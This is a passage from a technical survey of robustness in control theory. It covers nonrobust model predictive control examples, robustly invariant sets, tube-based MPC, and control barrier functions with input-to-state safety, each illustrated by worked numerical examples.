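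This argument assumes that the state arrives where the model predicted. If it doesn't, the remaining plan may violate a constraint, and the best valid plan may have a much higher cost. The optimal cost can therefore jump between neighbouring states. *Properties of Nonlinear MPC Solutions Illustrated with a Simple Example* shows that local minima in the optimization can also affect the continuity of the solution.

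A standard two-variable example has no tolerance at all:

x₁⁺ = x₁(1 − u), x₂⁺ = |x|u, with 0 ≤ u ≤ 1.

Let the stage cost be |x|², and require the plan to reach the target 0 exactly after N = 2 steps. The second input must be 0 for x₂ to end at zero, and an input of 0 leaves x₁ unchanged. The first input must therefore set x₁ to zero, which requires u = 1 unless x₁ is already zero. So the controller sends every state x with x₁ ≠ 0 to (0, |x|), which is as far from the target as x, and every state with x₁ = 0 to the target. The optimal cost is 2|x|² off the line x₁ = 0 and |x|² on it.

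An error of ε added to x₁ at each step keeps the state from ever landing on the line, so the controller repeats its first move forever. Each step increases the squared distance from the target by ε², so the state slowly moves away instead of converging.

Lengthening the horizon to N = 3 fixes this. The best first input is then u = x₁²/(x₁² + |x|²), which reduces the distance from the target by a factor of at least √2. The optimal cost becomes |x|² + 2x₁²|x|²/(x₁² + |x|²), which is continuous. An error of size δ leaves the state within about 3.4δ of the target.

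Stable systems that tolerate no error became widely known through *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust* (Grimm, Tuna and colleagues, 2004). The same group's conference paper, *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (2003), traces the problem to either state constraints or terminal constraints combined with short horizons. In both cases, arbitrarily small disturbances can prevent the state from converging even while it stays in the region where the optimization has a solution.

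State constraints can make a controller sensitive to small measurement errors, for example when a vehicle has to avoid an obstacle. The best plan passes the obstacle on the left when the vehicle is to the left of some dividing line, and on the right when it is to the right. Suppose the vehicle moves sideways at speed v and the controller chooses a side every T seconds. A measurement error slightly above vT/2 can then make the controller switch sides at every step, so the vehicle zigzags across the line. At 1 m/s, an error of about 5 cm is enough when T = 0.1 s, and about 5 mm when T = 0.01 s. Tuna, Sanfelice and colleagues, in *Hybrid MPC*, note that in such problems the tolerance for measurement noise necessarily shrinks to zero as the sampling period does, and they propose two modifications of MPC to increase it.

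### Conditions for inherent robustness

A controller designed without a disturbance model is inherently robust if it still tolerates small disturbances. Grimm and colleagues showed that linear MPC with a quadratic cost and linear constraints is always inherently robust, and that MPC with a nonlinear model is too if its optimal cost is continuous.

Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016), in *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC*, do not require the optimal cost to be continuous. They assume that:

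- the model and the cost terms are continuous;
- the set of allowed inputs is closed and bounded and contains the input that holds the state at the target;
- the stage cost grows with the distance of the state and input from the target;
- the terminal set is a sublevel set V_f ≤ τ with τ > 0, on which the simple controller works as described above;
- there are no hard constraints on the state.

Under these assumptions, for every sublevel set of the cost there is a δ > 0 such that the closed loop is ISS on that set for process and measurement errors up to δ.

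The proof compares the cost of one fixed plan from the predicted state with its cost from a slightly displaced state. The simple controller brings the last predicted state strictly inside the terminal set, so the same plan still satisfies the terminal constraint after a small displacement. The cost of a fixed plan depends continuously on the starting state, even though the minimum over all plans may not. The old plan therefore costs at most σ(|d|) more than predicted, and the new optimum cannot cost more than that plan. This gives the inequality of Grüne and Kellett, with a V that may be discontinuous. The proof fails in the two-variable example because the terminal set is a single point, which has no interior.

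The theorem also holds if the controller finds only a plan whose objective value is no higher than the old plan's, rather than the best plan. This matters because a nonlinear optimization may not finish within a sampling period.

One example is x⁺ = x(5u + 1/(1 + (x − 1)²)), with u between 0 and 1, a horizon of two steps and the terminal set from −0.5 to 0.5. Without input, 1 is an equilibrium. The controller applies no input at states just below 0.655. At states just above 0.655 it applies u ≈ 0.86, which sends the state up to 3.41, and the state then falls to 0.5. The optimal cost jumps from about 3.3 to 23 at 0.655, and it jumps again at 3.05. But the next state predicted by the model is always at least 0.069 from either jump, so additive errors smaller than 0.069 cannot push the state across one. For errors of at most 0.05, the state ends up within about 0.114 of the target.

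A disturbance can push the state past a hard constraint whatever the controller does, and the optimization then has no solution. Allan and colleagues therefore replace hard state constraints with large penalties, which allow a violation only when it is unavoidable or very small. *Reformulating Nonrobust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* does the same for three of the examples from Grimm and colleagues. If the state constraints stay hard, the robustness proof by Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright needs the extra assumption that the set of valid inputs varies continuously with the state.

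The jumps can even extend to the target. In *Inherent robustness of discontinuous MPC*, Allan and Rawlings (2018) study the system x₁⁺ = x₁ + u, x₂⁺ = x₂ + u³, which only a discontinuous controller can stabilize. Their MPC requires each plan to reach 0 exactly in three steps. On the curve x₂ = x₁³/9, the lowest-cost plan is three equal moves of −x₁/3. Just below the curve (for positive x₁), neither that plan nor any plan close to it reaches 0. At x₁ = 1, crossing the curve raises the predicted cost, excluding the current state's term, from 0.90 to at least 2.71.

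After one nominal step, though, the state must be able to reach 0 in two more moves. For positive x₁ this means x₂ ≥ x₁³/4, which puts the state at least 5x₁³/36 above the curve. This gap shrinks from 0.14 at x₁ = 1 to 0.00014 at x₁ = 0.1, so an error of fixed size can carry the state across the curve near 0. The cost is small on both sides there, so crossing does little harm. Allan and Rawlings prove that a gap of this kind guarantees ISS on every sublevel set, for small enough errors.

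All of these theorems guarantee that some δ > 0 exists but give little information about its size. Allan and colleagues point out that δ may shrink as the sublevel set grows. Linear optimal control has the same limitation. Its tolerance is never zero, but in 1978 John Doyle found examples where it is arbitrarily small.

### Ending near the target or reaching it

ISS guarantees only that the state ends up near the target, which is too weak when a parameter error does not move the target. *Beyond inherent robustness* (Kuntz and Rawlings, 2024) distinguishes two properties of a system with an unknown, possibly time-varying parameter error θ. Robust stability is ISS with θ as the disturbance. Strong stability drops the gain term, so |x(k)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, k) for every θ within the bound, and the state converges to the target despite the error.

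They illustrate the difference with an integrator, such as a storage tank whose pump has an uncertain strength:

x⁺ = x + (1 + θ)u, with −1 ≤ u ≤ 1.

The model assumes θ = 0. With a horizon of two steps and the stage cost (x² + u²)/2, the controller is u = −3x/5, cut off at −1 and 1. For |x| ≤ 5/3 the real system therefore follows

x⁺ = (2 − 3θ)x/5.

The factor lies strictly between −1 and 1 exactly when −1 < θ < 7/3. In this range the state also moves closer to the target when the input is at its limit, so every trajectory converges. This remains true if θ changes at each step, as long as it stays away from both ends of the range.

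| θ | Factor near the target | Behaviour from x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 1.3 | moves away by 0.5 per step |
| −1 | 1 | stays at 3 |
| −0.5 | 0.7 | converges |
| 0 | 0.4 | converges |
| 1 | −0.2 | converges, changing sides |
| 7/3 | −1 | alternates between −1/3 and 1/3 |
| 3 | −1.4 | ends up alternating between −1.96 and 2.04 |

At θ = −1 the pump does nothing, and below −1 it pushes the wrong way, so the state grows without bound. Above 7/3 the pump pushes the right way but too hard. Near the target, each step overshoots the target by more than the previous distance from it, and the oscillation grows until the limit on the input stops it, at an amplitude of at least about 5/3 even if θ is only slightly above 7/3. Kuntz and Rawlings note that trajectories remain bounded for θ above 7/3. But for θ above 11/3, some of them leave the interval [−3, 3], outside which the optimization has no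 solution.

Treating this error as an arbitrary disturbance gives a much weaker result. The error is θu, so its size never exceeds |θ|. This bound alone guarantees that the state ends up within 5|θ|/3 of the target if |θ| < 1. For θ = 0.5 that distance is 0.83, but the actual state shrinks by a factor of ten at each step once it is close to the target.

Kuntz and Rawlings prove strong stability for a large class of MPC controllers. In addition to the conditions of Allan and colleagues, they require quadratic costs, a target that remains an equilibrium for every θ, and a model with continuous derivatives in x and u. The derivatives make the error at most proportional to the distance from the target. For small enough θ, the nominal decrease in the optimal cost outweighs this error at every distance, as it did for proportional errors in continuous time. *Characterizing Robustness in Nonlinear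 Optimal Control* (2026) makes a similar argument in continuous time, with the nominal optimal cost as the Lyapunov function and a growth bound on the error.

Without differentiability the result can fail. Their counterexample passes the integrator's next state through a signed square root, so that x⁺ = sign(z)√|z| with z = x + (1 + θ)u. This function is continuous but has infinite slope at zero. With a horizon of one step, the controller is u = −x for |x| ≤ 1, which reaches the target in one step if θ = 0. With a gain error, the size of the next state is √(|θ||x|), which is larger than |x| whenever 0 < |x| < |θ|. For θ = 0.25, a state that starts at 0.01 moves to distances of 0.05, 0.11 and 0.17 from the target and approaches a distance of 0.25. The system is robustly stable, and the state settles closer to the target as the gain error shrinks, but it converges to the target only if the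 error is zero. Differentiability is not necessary, though, since another of their examples lacks it and is still strongly stable for gain errors of up to 50%.

Their larger test is a simulated pendulum that a motor must swing from hanging to upright. The controller looks 20 steps of 0.1 seconds ahead. Its model ignores air resistance, assumes a motor gain of 5 and approximates the motion within each step by a straight line. The pendulum still reached the upright position when they added moderate air resistance. Raising the true gain to as much as 14 made the motion oscillate heavily before it settled. Lowering it to 1 left the motor too weak to overcome gravity, so the pendulum did not reach the target. Extreme cases, such as a gain of 25 or a motor that pushes in the wrong direction, also prevented stability.

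The theorem guarantees strong stability for all errors smaller than some unknown δ, so it does not predict where these limits lie. In the paper's formulation, the straight-line approximation alone counts as an error of size 1. The theorem therefore covers the simulated pendulum only if δ is larger than 1, which the paper does not prove.

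## Robustly invariant sets and the error at which they vanish

The theorems on predictive control guarantee that some tolerance δ > 0 exists, without giving its size. For linear models we can often compute the threshold exactly by searching for robustly invariant sets directly, rather than only among the sublevel sets of a Lyapunov function.

### Testing a set

In discrete time, let the real system be x⁺ = f̂(x) + w, where the error w can be any element of a set W. Obtaining W from data is a separate problem. A set S is robustly invariant if f̂(x) + w lies in S for every x in S and every w in W. Rawlings (2022), in *Nonlinear model predictive control*, uses a weaker definition that requires this only for errors up to some δ > 0, however small. We fix W in advance so that we can ask how large it may be.

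In continuous time the state cannot jump, so only the boundary matters. Mitio Nagumo proved in 1942 that a closed set is invariant if and only if the velocity at each boundary point does not point out of the set. For robust invariance this must hold for every allowed error. On a flat face with outward unit normal n, the condition for errors of size at most δ is

n·f̂(x) + δ ≤ 0,

and at a corner it must hold for each face that meets there. This extends the decrease-margin test to sets with corners, where V would have no gradient.

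Nagumo's condition guarantees that a set is invariant only if each starting point has a single trajectory. Under ẋ = 3x^(2/3), the velocity at 0 is zero, so the set x ≤ 0 satisfies the condition, but the solution x = t³ starts at 0 and leaves the set. This cannot happen if the model's right-hand side has bounded slope in x.

For the linear model ẋ₁ = −x₁ + 10x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂ from the second section, consider the box |x₁| ≤ 11δ, |x₂| ≤ δ. On the face x₁ = 11δ, the nominal outward velocity is at most −11δ + 10δ = −δ, which offsets the worst error. On the face x₂ = δ, it is also −δ. The box is therefore robustly invariant, and its corners are about 11.05δ from the target. This bound is as good as the one from the best ellipsoid found earlier, and it took no optimization.

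The box also shows that x₁ is ten times as sensitive to error in the second equation as to error in the first, which a single error bound δ does not capture. If the error is at most a in the first equation and b in the second, the same argument gives |x₁| ≤ a + 10b, and constant errors reach this bound. To keep |x₁| below 1, the first equation may be off by nearly 1 if the second is exact, but the second may be off by just under 0.1 even if the first is exact.

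When a change of coordinates decouples the variables of a linear model, a formula gives an invariant set. If a coordinate z follows ż = λz + e with λ < 0 and |e| ≤ β, then the set |z| ≤ β/|λ| is invariant. Angheluță, Gheorghe and colleagues (2025), in *Tight displacement-based formation control under bounded disturbances*, use this to keep groups of vehicles in formation. They illustrate it with ẋ₁ = −2x₂ + d₁, ẋ₂ = x₁ − 3x₂ + d₂, where each error is at most 0.2 in size. The combinations x₁ − x₂ and 2x₂ − x₁ decay at rates 1 and 2, with errors of up to 0.4 and 0.6, so the parallelogram defined by |x₁ − x₂| ≤ 0.4 and |2x₂ − x₁| ≤ 0.3 is invariant.

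This parallelogram fits inside the box |x₁| ≤ 1.1, |x₂| ≤ 0.7. The paper states that the box is invariant too, but the box fails Nagumo's condition. At the corner x₁ = 1.1, x₂ = −0.7, the nominal model alone gives ẋ₁ = 1.4, so the flow points outward. Trajectories end up near the parallelogram, but one that starts in the box can leave the box first.

### The smallest set

Suppose the model is x⁺ = Ax + w, where A is stable and W is closed, bounded and convex and contains 0. A trajectory that starts at 0 is at w₀ after one step, at Aw₀ + w₁ after two, and so on. The states it can reach or approach form the set

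F = W ⊕ AW ⊕ A²W ⊕ …,

where P ⊕ Q, the Minkowski sum, contains every sum of an element of P and an element of Q. Mulagaleti, Bemporad and Zanon (2023), in *Computation of safe disturbance sets using implicit RPI sets*, state that F is the smallest robustly invariant set. To see why, take any closed, nonempty robustly invariant set. If the error happens to be zero at every step, the state converges to 0, so the set contains 0. It must then also contain everything that errors can reach from 0.

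A safe region therefore contains a robustly invariant set if and only if it contains F, as *Computation of Input Disturbance Sets for Constrained Output Reachability* (2021) notes.

For x⁺ = 0.8x + w with |w| ≤ δ, the terms of the sum are intervals with radii δ, 0.8δ, 0.64δ and so on, which add up to 5δ. If the safe region is |x| ≤ 3, the tolerance threshold is δ = 0.6. This threshold is sharp, because a constant error of 0.61 would move the state towards 3.05.

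In two or more dimensions F usually has infinitely many corners, and an exact description exists only in special cases, for example if some power of A is zero. Simply cutting the sum off after s terms gives a set that is too small to be invariant. Raković, Kerrigan and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant approximations of the minimal robust positively invariant set*, enlarge the truncated sum just enough to repair this. Because A is stable, A^sW shrinks as s grows. If W has 0 in its interior, there is therefore an s for which A^sW fits inside αW with α < 1. The approximation is

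F(α, s) = (1 − α)⁻¹(W ⊕ AW ⊕ … ⊕ A^(s−1)W).

F(α, s) is invariant if applying A and then adding W gives a set inside F(α, s). Applying A moves each term one place along the sum, and the last becomes (1 − α)⁻¹A^sW, which lies in α(1 − α)⁻¹W. Adding W to this last term gives a set inside (1 − α)⁻¹W, which is the first term of F(α, s). The truncated sum lies inside F, so F(α, s) is at most 1/(1 − α) times as large as F.

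Their example is a two-variable system that, with its controller, follows

x₁⁺ = −0.17x₁ − 0.03x₂ + w₁, x₂⁺ = −1.17x₁ − 0.03x₂ + w₂.

If each error is at most δ, one term is not enough, because A can stretch W by a factor of 1.2. Two terms give α = 0.27, three give 0.09 and five give 0.008. With five terms, the set extends to 2.61δ in the x₂ direction, while F extends to 2.60δ.

The method also extends to models whose matrix is uncertain. In *On the Minimal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions*, Kouramas, Raković and colleagues approximate the smallest robustly invariant set as closely as desired, provided the system would converge without the additional error w. For x⁺ = ax + w, where |w| ≤ δ and a can take any value from 0.7 to 0.9 at each step, this set has radius 10δ, because the worst case is a = 0.9 throughout. The safe region |x| ≤ 3 therefore tolerates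 additional errors only up to 0.3.

Mulagaleti and colleagues address the inverse problem, fixing the constraints and searching for an error set W, of almost any shape, for which the reachable states fill as much of the allowed region as possible without leaving it. One application is a plant with several local controllers, each of which treats its neighbours' influence as an error. W then limits how far each neighbour may move.

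### The largest set

The smallest set gives the threshold but not all the initial states from which the system stays safe. We can find those by removing states from the safe region X step by step. Let C₀ = X, and let C₁ contain the states in X whose next state lies in C₀ for every error. C₂ contains the states in X whose next state lies in C₁ for every error, and so on. C_k is the set of states from which k safe steps are guaranteed. The sets shrink, and their limit is the largest robustly invariant set inside X. If some C_k is empty, X contains no robustly invariant set.

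For x⁺ = 0.8x + w with |w| ≤ δ and the safe region |x| ≤ 3, each step replaces the radius r with (r − δ)/0.8, capped at 3. At δ = 0.6 the radius stays at 3, so the whole safe region is invariant. At δ = 0.7 the radius falls to 2.875, 2.72, 2.52 and so on, reaching 0.52 after eight steps. The next set is empty because 0.52 is less than δ, so even a start at exactly 0 does not guarantee nine safe steps.

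So the largest set is the full region for δ up to the threshold and is empty beyond it. The smallest set grows steadily with δ and reaches the edge of the region at δ = 0.6, where the two sets coincide. The cubic system of the second section has the same structure, except that its dynamics set the outer limit. The two radii in that example are the radii of its smallest and largest bounded robustly invariant sets, and they merge at the tolerance threshold.

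### Limited control

When a controller chooses an input u, the recursion keeps a state if at least one allowed input brings the next state into the previous set for every error. The controller chooses u knowing the present state but not the coming error. A set is called robustly control invariant if some controller can make it robustly invariant in this way.

Take the unstable system

x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, with |u| ≤ 1 and |w| ≤ δ.

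At the edge x = r of an interval, the best input is u = −1, and the worst next state is 1.2r − 1 + δ. This is at most r if

r ≤ 5(1 − δ).

Beyond a radius of 5(1 − δ), the instability is stronger than the controller. If the safe region extends farther than that, the largest invariant interval has radius 5(1 − δ), which is 4 for δ = 0.2 and 1 for δ = 0.8.

The interval disappears before δ reaches 1, where the formula would shrink it to a point. Whatever the controller does, the next state can be anywhere within δ of the predicted one, so no invariant set can be narrower than an interval of radius δ. We therefore also need r ≥ δ, and both conditions can hold only if δ ≤ 5/6. At δ = 5/6 the largest invariant interval still has a radius of about 0.83, and for any larger δ there is none.

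The jump occurs because the controller must act before it knows the error. If it could see each w first, it could keep the state within 5(1 − δ) for every δ up to 1, and the interval would shrink gradually to a point.

The smallest set depends on the controller. With u = −1.2x, the predicted next state is always 0, so the smallest set is |x| ≤ δ, and no other controller gives a smaller one. Keeping the state in this set takes inputs of up to 1.2δ, so this controller also works only up to δ = 5/6.

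Above the threshold, no controller can keep the state bounded if the error always pushes the predicted state farther from 0. After one step the distance from 0 is at least δ, and from then on it grows, because the worst error turns a distance of |x| into at least 1.2|x| − 1 + δ. With δ = 0.84, a state that starts at 0 under the best control takes 27 steps to get more than 5 from 0, so a 20-step test under the worst error would not reveal the problem.

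Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025), in *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, derive conditions of this kind for linear systems with any number of variables. For a single variable with x⁺ = λx + u + w, |u| ≤ ū and a safe region |x| ≤ R with λR > ū, no controller can guarantee safety if

- δ > ū/λ, when λ ≥ 1;
- δ > (1 − λ)R + ū, when 0 < λ < 1.

The error threshold is 5/6 in the unstable case with λ = 1.2 and ū = 1, and 0.6 in the stable case with λ = 0.8, R = 3 and no control. A larger safe region raises the threshold in the stable case, because the restoring force grows with distance from the origin. The formula for the unstable case does not include the region's size. Extending the safe region from 5 to 500 does not raise that threshold, because the controller cannot bring the state back from the added part.

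Trodden and colleagues consider attackers who add false signals to the control input. An attacker who cancels every input needs errors as large as the inputs, which means δ = 1 in the example. Their result shows that errors 1/λ times as large are enough.

With more variables, they look at each direction in which the system expands or contracts by a fixed factor. One of their examples has two unstable directions, with factors 1.2 and −1.5, and inputs between −0.5 and 1. In the first direction the input has a strength of only 0.44, while errors of up to α in each variable can add up to 1.285α. Their formula rules out every controller for α above 0.286. It treats the two ends of the asymmetric input range separately. The interval argument above gives a sharper limit if the interval need not be centred on 0. The input range has a half-width of 0.75, so the threshold is at most 0.44 × 0.75/(1.2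 × 1.285), or about 0.215. These conditions only rule controllers out, so they never prove that a smaller error is safe.

Proving safety requires an invariant set, which the recursion may not produce. *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* (2016) points out that the sets C_k approach the largest invariant set but are generally not invariant themselves. In the example with δ = 0.5 and the safe region |x| ≤ 5, the radii 5, 4.58, 4.24 and so on approach 2.5 but never reach it, so stopping after any finite number of steps gives a set that the state can leave. The paper offers one method that accepts an arbitrarily small violation of the constraints and another that gives an invariant set inside the largest one.

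It also helps to start the recursion from a small invariant set, because every set that follows is then invariant too, and we can stop at any step with a valid certificate. Starting from |x| ≤ 0.5, the radii grow to 0.83, 1.11 and so on, again approaching 2.5.

### Planning inside a tube

The smallest set also lets a predictive controller handle errors explicitly. Tube-based predictive control plans a trajectory z with the nominal model, as if there were no error, and adds a simple feedback that pulls the real state x towards the plan. The input is u = v + K(x − z), where v is the planned input and K a fixed gain. Subtracting the plan from the real system gives

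e⁺ = (A + BK)e + w, with e = x − z,

where B describes how the input acts on the state. The deviation e follows a linear system of the kind treated above, so if it starts in the smallest set F of that system it never leaves. The real trajectory stays in a tube with cross-section F around the plan.

To leave room for the tube, the planner must restrict the states z and inputs v so that z + e is safe and v + Ke is allowed for every e in F. If the plan satisfies these tightened constraints, the real system satisfies the original ones.

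In the example with λ = 1.2, let δ = 0.3, K = −0.7 and the safe region |x| ≤ 4. The deviation follows e⁺ = 0.5e + w, so it stays within 0.6, and the feedback uses up to 0.42 of the input range. The plan must therefore satisfy |z| ≤ 3.4 and |v| ≤ 0.58. With this input the nominal model can hold states up to 0.58/0.2 = 2.9, and adding the deviation of 0.6 gives 3.5. This equals 5(1 − δ), the half-width of the largest invariant interval, so the tube covers the whole interval.

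The tube disappears at a smaller error, though, because the feedback needs inputs of up to 1.4δ, which exceeds the whole input range once δ is above 0.714. At δ = 0.75 a better controller could still keep the state within 1.25, but this gain leaves no feasible plan. A gain of −1.2 brings the threshold back to 5/6.

A fixed tube is also wider than necessary at the start of a plan. If each plan begins at the measured state, the deviation in the example is at most 0.3 after one step, 0.45 after two and 0.525 after three. Some versions therefore tighten the constraints gradually, using only the terms of the sum accumulated by each step.

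The same idea can protect a system from a controller that has no guarantees of its own. Schoellig and colleagues describe a predictive safety filter, which checks whether each proposed input leaves a backup plan that leads safely into a known invariant set. If there is none, the filter changes the input as little as possible. It tightens the constraints on the backup plan to account for model error.

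### Cost in higher dimensions

The examples so far have one or two variables. With more, the computation depends on how we represent the sets.

A polyhedron, a region with flat faces, can represent the sets in these recursions exactly if W, the safe region and the input range are all polyhedra. But *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) notes that repeated Minkowski sums can make its description prohibitively large. An ellipsoid needs only a symmetric matrix, however long the recursion runs. A zonotope is a sum of line segments, so two zonotopes can be added by joining their lists of segments. Another method is to cover the state space with a grid and compute a value at every point. Schoellig and colleagues note that this comes close to the largest safe set, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables.

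The table shows how much each method has to store if W is a box and we add ten terms, from W to A⁹W. The grid has 100 points along each axis.

| Variables | Ellipsoid (numbers) | Zonotope (numbers) | Polyhedron (faces, at most) | Grid (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 40 | 40 | 10⁴ |
| 4 | 10 | 160 | 19,760 | 10⁸ |
| 6 | 21 | 360 | 10.9 million | 10¹² |
| 10 | 55 | 1,000 | 3.8 trillion | 10²⁰ |

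The zonotope and the polyhedron in the table are the same set, so only the polyhedral description needs the faces. We can check whether the smallest set fits into a safe region without computing them. For each constraint n·x ≤ b, we add up the largest values of n·w, n·Aw, n·A²w and so on, and compare the sum with b. If we compute these sums for δ = 1, the tolerance threshold is the smallest ratio of b to the sum across all constraints. This is quick even for a hundred variables. Mulagaleti and colleagues use the same shortcut and never construct the invariant set explicitly.

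The largest set is harder to compute because the recursion also intersects each set with the safe region, and the intersection of two zonotopes is generally not a zonotope. The intersection of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid either, and Angheluță and colleagues note that the restricted structure of ellipsoids often leads to conservative results.

The tolerance lost by using an ellipsoid is easy to compute for n separate copies of x⁺ = 0.8x + w, each with |w| ≤ δ and the safety constraint |x| ≤ 3. The box of all safe states is invariant up to δ = 0.6, for any n. An invariant ellipsoid must fit inside that box and contain the smallest invariant set, whose corners are 5δ√n from 0. The best choice is the ball of radius 3, which is invariant only up to δ = 0.6/√n. For ten variables this limit is 0.19, less than a third of what the system tolerates.

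A compromise is to fix the directions of a polyhedron's faces in advance and optimize only their positions. *A One-step Approach to Computing a Polytopic Robust Positively Invariant Set* (Trodden, 2015) finds the smallest invariant set of this form with a single linear program, a type of problem that computers routinely solve with thousands of variables. *Optimized Robust Control Invariant Sets for Constrained Linear Discrete-Time Systems*, by Raković, Mayne and colleagues, also uses one linear program to check whether a given family contains a suitable set when control is limited. If it does not, a set outside the family may still exist. The true threshold therefore lies between the largest δ for which such a program succeeds and the smallest δ for which the conditions of Trodden and colleagues rule out every controller.

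## Barrier functions and input-to-state safety

The methods of the previous section compute a set that stays invariant under the error. Engineers often start instead with a controller, designed for speed or comfort, and a description of the states to avoid. Barrier functions let them correct the controller only when it is about to drive the system into one of those states.

### The barrier condition

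Let h be a function of the state that is non-negative on the safe set and negative outside it. It is a barrier function if, for some number α > 0, every trajectory satisfies

ḣ ≥ −αh.

So h may fall, but only slowly when it is close to zero. The product e^{αt}h changes at the rate e^{αt}(ḣ + αh), which is never negative, so h(t) is at least e^{−αt}h(0) and never turns negative if h(0) ≥ 0.

At the boundary, where h = 0, the condition reduces to ḣ ≥ 0, which is Nagumo's condition. Outside the set, where h is negative, it forces h to increase, so a state that has left the set moves back towards it. *Barrier States Theory for Safety-Critical Multi-Objective Control* (Almubarak, Sadegh and Theodorou, 2023) explains that inside the set, the term αh lets the state move closer to the boundary. Earlier conditions did not allow this, so they made every smaller set h ≥ c invariant too, while the newer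 condition requires only the safe set itself to be invariant.

### Safety filters

With a control input u, the system becomes ẋ = f̂(x) + g(x)u. Then ḣ = L_f h + L_g h·u, where L_f h = ∇h·f̂ is the rate at which h would change without control, and L_g h = ∇h·g is the effect of the control on h. We call h a control barrier function if at every state some u satisfies the barrier condition. If u can be arbitrarily large, the condition can be impossible to satisfy only where L_g h = 0, because the control has no effect on h there.

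Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, show that a sensible-looking h can fail to be a control barrier function. They want to keep an inverted pendulum's angle θ and angular speed ω small, and try h = 1 − θ²/a² − ω²/b². When the pendulum leans by exactly a and is momentarily at rest, h is zero, and ḣ is zero whatever the torque. Slightly farther out, the barrier condition fails. Subtracting θω/(ab) from h tilts the elliptical safe set, and the torque then affects ḣ at those states. The new h is a control barrier function for any α up to b/a.

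The predictive safety filter of the previous section has to find a backup plan at each step. A filter based on a control barrier function only has to replace the existing controller's command with the closest one that satisfies the barrier condition. This is a quadratic program that minimizes a squared distance under a linear constraint, and it is small enough to solve at every control step. With one constraint, the solution has a formula. If the original command violates the condition, the filter adds just enough correction in the direction of L_g h to satisfy it. Aaron Ames and colleagues developed this approach, and *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) applies it to adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

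*Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* (Krstic, 2021) uses a simple example, which we can picture as a cart that must not pass x = 0. The control is the cart's speed, so ẋ = u, and h = −x is the distance left. With α = 1 per second, the filter limits the speed to the remaining distance divided by one second. If an operator commands 5 m/s, the cart keeps that speed until it is 5 m from x = 0, then slows down and approaches x = 0 without reaching it.

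### How far an error pushes the state out

The filter changes the command as little as possible, so whenever it intervenes, it satisfies the condition with equality. At the boundary this gives ḣ = 0, so the decrease margin is zero and any model error in the wrong direction pushes the state out of the safe set. Tolerating model error therefore requires a larger correction.

What saves the situation is that the condition also holds outside the set. If the error lowers ḣ by at most δ, then ḣ ≥ −αh − δ. The quantity h + δ/α therefore satisfies the original barrier condition, so it never turns negative if it starts non-negative, and

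h ≥ −δ/α.

If h is a distance, as for the cart, any velocity error of at most δ has this effect. For a general h, δ has to be multiplied by the slope |∇h|. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) is an early analysis of barrier functions under such perturbations.

If the cart's real speed differs from the command by up to 0.2 m/s, the cart can end up 0.2 m past the line, and a constant error of 0.2 m/s toward the line pushes it that far. Raising α to 4 reduces this to 0.05 m, but then the cart drives at full speed until it is 1.25 m away and has to brake at 20 m/s² instead of 5 m/s².

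The bound is useful only where the barrier condition holds. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, give an example with safe set x ≥ 0, where h equals sin(πx/2) between −1 and 1 and stays at −1 for all smaller x. Since h is never below −1, every state satisfies h ≥ −δ/α when δ ≥ α, so the bound rules out no states.

### Input-to-state safety

Errors often enter through the control input, because a motor or brake does not deliver exactly the commanded input. The system is then ẋ = f̂(x) + g(x)(u + d) with |d| ≤ δ, and the error lowers ḣ by up to |L_g h|δ. If |L_g h| grows without bound with the state, no constant bounds this reduction.

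Kolathaya and Ames use ẋ = −x + x²u as an example, with the safe set x ≤ 2. The controller u = 0 is safe, but a constant error d = 1 drives the state from x = 2 to infinity. Constant errors can do the same in the similar systems of the section on input-to-state stability.

Their remedy is to require more of the command where the control, and therefore the error, has a strong effect on h. In the notation that Alan and colleagues use, the new condition is

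L_f h + L_g h·u ≥ −αh + |L_g h|²/ε,

with a number ε > 0 that the engineer chooses. Let s = |L_g h|. The error takes away at most sδ, and the extra term adds s²/ε. Completing the square gives

s²/ε − sδ = (s/√ε − √ε·δ/2)² − εδ²/4 ≥ −εδ²/4.

The unbounded quantity s has disappeared. What remains is ḣ ≥ −αh − εδ²/4, and by the argument above

h ≥ −εδ²/(4α).

The controller does not need to know δ. The same design works for errors of every size, as long as the condition holds at the states they lead to, and the violation shrinks to zero as the error does. Kolathaya and Ames call a set input-to-state safe if, for some class K function γ, the larger set h ≥ −γ(δ) is invariant under every error of size at most δ. They modelled this definition on input-to-state stability and credit Romdlony and Jayawardhana with the original notion, from 2016.

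Krstic objects to the name "input-to-state safety" because the property concerns a disturbance, while "input" in control theory also means the control. He argues that the term "input-to-state stability" has already caused enough confusion of this kind. He proposes "disturbance-to-state safety", and traces controllers with the property back to a 2006 paper on regulating a system to a boundary without overshooting it. Most of the literature has kept "input-to-state safety".

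In the example, the extra term with ε = 1 gives the controller u = −x², and the formula guarantees x ≤ 2 + δ²/4. This bound is pessimistic. At x = 2 the nominal velocity is −18 and the error adds at most 4δ, so the original set stays invariant up to δ = 4.5. More generally, the extra term offsets the error wherever |L_g h| ≥ εδ, and if this holds on the whole boundary, nothing leaves the set. The example also shows that a barrier function certifies little beyond h. From any start below −1, the same controller drives the state to minus infinity even without error, and this counts as safe because h = 2 − x keeps growing.

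### Tuning the margin

A small ε gives a small violation, but the extra term acts everywhere, including far inside the safe set where nobody needs it. Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, therefore let ε depend on h. Their choice is ε(h) = ε₀e^{λh}, which is small near the boundary and outside it, and large deep inside. The guaranteed lower bound h* is now the solution of

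αh* = −ε(h*)δ²/4.

The proof requires that ε not decrease as h grows. Below h*, the term −αh is larger than at h*, and the condition on ε keeps the loss ε(h)δ²/4 from being larger, so h rises.

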